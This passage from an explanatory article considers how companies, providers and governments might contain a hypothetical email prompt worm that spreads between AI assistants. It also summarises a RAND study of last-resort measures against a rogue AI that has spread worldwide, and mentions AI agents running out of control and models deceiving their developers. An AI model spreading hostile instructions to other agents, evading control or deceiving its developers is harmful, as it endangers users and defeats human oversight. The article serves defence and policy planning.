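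The framework recommends discussing a scenario every quarter, along with hands-on drills. A company that relies on the assistant could use one of these to test whether its staff can still process invoices without it. Nelson and colleagues also suggest setting a time limit for each containment measure, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. Without these limits, a company may leave automatic sending off indefinitely, or switch it back on because somebody important has complained.

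### Who can switch off a shared assistant

For 50,000 companies, the answer depends on where the assistant runs. The table compares the provider's service with two alternatives.

| Where the assistant runs | Who can switch it off | What else stops | Who restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the provider's servers | The provider for everyone, or an administrator for one company | Drafting, scheduling and invoice work, including at uninfected companies | The provider restores the service, and each company checks its own mail, memory and connected tools |
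| On a company's servers, using a model from an AI company | The company, or the AI company by cancelling its key | Any other product that uses the same key | The company, with a new key |
| On people's own computers, like OpenClaw | Each owner | Whatever the owner has the agent do | Each owner |

The provider would be able to act fastest, but it would have good reasons to hesitate. If each of the 50,000 companies had 200 users, and the assistant saved each user half an hour a day, a complete shutdown would cost

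50,000 × 200 × 0.5 = 5 million hours

of work a day. The provider could do much less harm by disabling only automatic sending and new memories. Users could still ask for drafts, although someone might send an infected draft without reading it. The provider should therefore also search outgoing mail for the worm's text.

A company could agree to this beforehand. Nelson and colleagues suggest authorising Internet and cloud providers to contain some incidents automatically on a customer's behalf. Their example is a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline, but a contract could give the assistant's provider similar authority. The contract should also say whether the provider may delete memories, because clearing all 50,000 would destroy legitimate notes and much of the evidence.

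The coalition wants providers to take responsibility for the model, its infrastructure and standard safeguards, and wants customers to monitor their own use and detect incidents. That division works badly against a worm, because each customer sees only a few odd emails, while the provider might see the same paragraph leaving 300 companies in one morning. The provider should be mainly responsible for detecting worms, within the limits of its privacy promises.

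### Passing the warning between companies

The worm would also reach people who use other assistants. CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 to help companies share information about this sort of incident. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of companies and government agencies, developed the playbook, drawing on two exercises held in 2024. It has checklists of what to report about an incident or a flaw, and it explains how CISA can pass the information on. Companies can mark how widely others may share what they report.

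In the scenario, the provider could send CISA the worm's text, the route it uses and the signs of infection. CISA could then alert rival providers, which could search for the same text. This is much better than expecting a company to find the right person at each competitor during an emergency. NIST's guidance also supports sharing, because attackers often use the same method against several organisations at once.

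The scheme is voluntary, and it may be slow. CISA issued its alert about the Shai-Hulud worm eight days after the public learned of it. Legal uncertainty may also discourage companies from taking part. The playbook relied on protections in a 2015 law that lapsed in the autumn of 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it. A company's lawyers should check whether those protections are in force before an incident, because checking during an outbreak could easily take up the first day.

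This scheme gives CISA no power to switch off the provider's assistant. CISA can advise and coordinate, but the people with access to the servers have to act.

### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, considers a far worse, hypothetical emergency in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will. The AI can function without human maintainers and poses an imminent threat to people on a huge scale. No known AI system fits this description. Vermeer examines three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

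The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. At the pulse's maximum strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, even a conductor one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which could ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth, and many devices have some protection against voltage surges. Data centres might therefore survive much better than the surrounding power grid. Nobody could be sure without trying it.

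A single explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the United States would need

150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150

explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, people would also have wrecked the power and communications they needed to fight it. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances. Where officials know which data centres the AI is using, cutting their power would do far less damage.

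Shutting down the Internet would be less violent but still very harmful, since banks, emergency services and power companies depend on it. It would also be difficult. One way would be for the largest network operators to stop telling other networks how to reach them, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.

Another approach targets the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States, which would give the US government an advantage. But many other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would probably fail only after a day. An AI that had saved the numerical addresses would not need lookups.

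The government could also try to disconnect the internet's physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would remain, though, so this might only slow the AI down.

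None of these methods would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied. People would still have to do that, without the Internet to coordinate the work. The sites that disconnected in 1988 had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the AI needed. A "hunter/killer" program would look for the AI and delete it. Reaper did something like this to Creeper in the early 1970s, but Creeper was a simple program that didn't resist. A modern version is speculative, and its makers might lose control of it too. The vermin would also slow the computers they occupied, including any at hospitals or power companies.

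Vermeer concludes that the available tools for stopping an AI everywhere at once are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. His assessment is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as dividing up networks, so it doesn't show that responders would be helpless against a worm in one company or one provider's service.

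For the email worm, these options would be grossly excessive. They might also fail, because a temporary Internet shutdown would leave the worm's text in mailboxes and memories, from which it could spread again after reconnection. Having the provider switch it off would be faster and cheaper. A worm that carries its own model, like the one built in Toronto, has no provider that can do this, but isolating the infected networks would be a better first step than shutting down unaffected ones too.

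### What companies must report

As of December 2026, four sets of rules are especially relevant to companies that develop AI models or software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it explains how developers of the most capable models can meet a legal duty to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

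| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report follows 14 days after a fix for a flaw is available, or a month after the fuller notice of an incident | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The manufacturer must tell affected users, and the authorities may warn the public |
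| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not automatically |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, one of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | Through anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
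| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A serious safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Mainly through the office's annual reports |

If the assistant were part of a product sold in the EU, the worm would probably count as the exploitation of a flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the provider would have to give an early warning within a day. But the act may not cover services that people use only through a website, and volunteers who give software away generally have no such duty. The rules may therefore miss some of the agents that would be hardest to clean.

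California's law would probably not require a report. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers certain cases of a model deceiving its developer, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A worm that stole email from thousands of companies could meet none of these conditions. The threshold spares the state many minor reports, but the state may not hear about an outbreak while it is still small enough to contain.

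Other laws might apply because of what the worm stole. The coalition's framework lists European privacy law and the breach notification laws of all 50 American states, along with special rules for banks and health data. Each affected customer might have to work out its own duties. The provider could save them a lot of time by telling each one which mailboxes the worm reached and when.

Even the shorter deadlines are slow compared with a worm. If the number of infected assistants doubled every day, it would grow eightfold in 72 hours. After 15 days the factor would be

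2¹⁵ = 32,768

or about two-thirds of the 50,000 companies if the worm had begun with a single assistant at one company and infected one more company each time. (Growth would slow before then as uninfected companies became scarce.) A report on the fifteenth day would help investigators understand the outbreak, but it would do very little to contain it. The provider should warn its customers as soon as it has useful advice, whatever the legal deadline.

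### A channel between Washington and Beijing

A worm could cross borders before anyone knew who had released it. RAND explored the diplomatic side of this problem in one of its *Infinite Potential* exercises, in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. According to RAND's full report, the players learned about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and that nobody knew the agents' motives. Identifying the source proved crucial because it would shape how other countries responded.

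Axios reported that in September 2026, after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel connects governments, so it does not give companies a new reporting duty. Its most obvious use would be to prevent a false accusation. If the email worm seemed to come from servers in China, Beijing could use the channel to say that it had found the same worm and was trying to stop it.

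Washington would have reason to doubt such a message, since a government that had launched the worm might say the same thing. Evidence such as logs from before the outbreak or a working method of containment would help. The channel would be especially important before any drastic measure like those Vermeer describes, because an unexplained nuclear explosion in space would look like an attack.

How quickly countries can warn each other may depend on how quickly each government learns of an incident. Under California's rules, a company may have 15 days to report even a critical incident.

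### When secrecy helps

Attacks are usually kept secret so that other people can't copy them. In the scenario, the provider would be right to leave the worm's text out of a public warning even though thousands of strangers would already have it in their mailboxes, because they might not recognise it. MIT's team similarly withheld the decompiled code in 1988.

A company may also want time to protect victims who have not yet installed a fix. How much this matters depends on who has to apply the fix. A short silence does users little harm if nobody is exploiting the flaw and the provider can repair it centrally, as Microsoft did with Copilot. But OpenClaw owners have to install fixes themselves, and there is no practical way to tell tens of thousands of them in secret.

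Publicity could also alert the attacker, who might then delete evidence or do more damage before losing access. This can justify waiting a few hours while responders revoke credentials and copy logs. It is a weak reason to wait for weeks, especially with a worm, which keeps spreading by itself whether or not its author knows it has been discovered.

### When disclosure helps

The strongest reason to disclose a compromise is that other people may already be victims. They can search their own records once they know what to look for, and some may hold the missing evidence, as Hugging Face did in July.

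A company could warn those people privately, without helping attackers, if it knows who they are. The provider in the scenario could contact its 50,000 customers, but the worm would also have gone to their suppliers, clients and relatives. A private warning to the customers and a simpler public one for everybody else would cover both groups.

Disclosure also lets outsiders check a company's account. A company investigating itself may overlook its own mistakes or begin its account at a date that makes it look better. It can object that the evidence contains secrets and offer to let outside experts examine it confidentially. This is reasonable, but readers still have to trust the company if it can edit what the experts publish, as OpenAI could with the METR and Redwood Research report. An examiner appointed by a regulator would have less reason than these experts to worry about losing access.

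Public attention can force a reluctant company to repair a flaw, but the repair may be hurried and miss something, as the Nx team's did. Pressure works better when someone also tests the repair. It would help if the person who found the flaw saw the fix before the company announced that the problem was over.

### Three proposals

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed making it easier for outsiders to report flaws to AI companies through a standard form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre that would pass reports to every company affected. The centre would be valuable against prompt worms because the same text may work on assistants from several providers. A researcher who told only one provider would leave the others vulnerable, and might not know whom else to tell.

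Each extra recipient could leak the worm's text, so the centre should send it only to the people who maintain each provider's filters. The centre would also need enough staff to sort useful reports from mistaken ones, which AI tools can now write in large numbers.

Anthropic took a more selective approach with Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, so they could find and fix them before attackers had similar tools. This makes sense when a few organisations maintain software that nearly everyone uses, because small companies benefit when they install the fixes.

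But the company has no say in which organisations get the warning first, and it may be running a program that none of them maintain. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix, so everyone outside the selected group may have very little time to install it. For the email worm, the group would need to include assistant providers that compete with Anthropic.

Both approaches depend heavily on companies and researchers choosing to cooperate. Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has called for mandatory reporting instead. A company that reports an incident may suffer bad publicity and lawsuits that a competitor avoids by keeping quiet. Requiring both to report would reduce this disadvantage.

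A reporting duty might lead companies to investigate less, so that they have less to report, or to send regulators too many trivial incidents. A rule could limit both problems by defining reportable events that are easy to recognise and hard to ignore. One such event would be an agent passing hostile instructions to another organisation's agent, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The first report could be a few lines, sent within 24 hours and marked as provisional. The rule should also penalise companies that fail to keep the logs they would need to notice such events.
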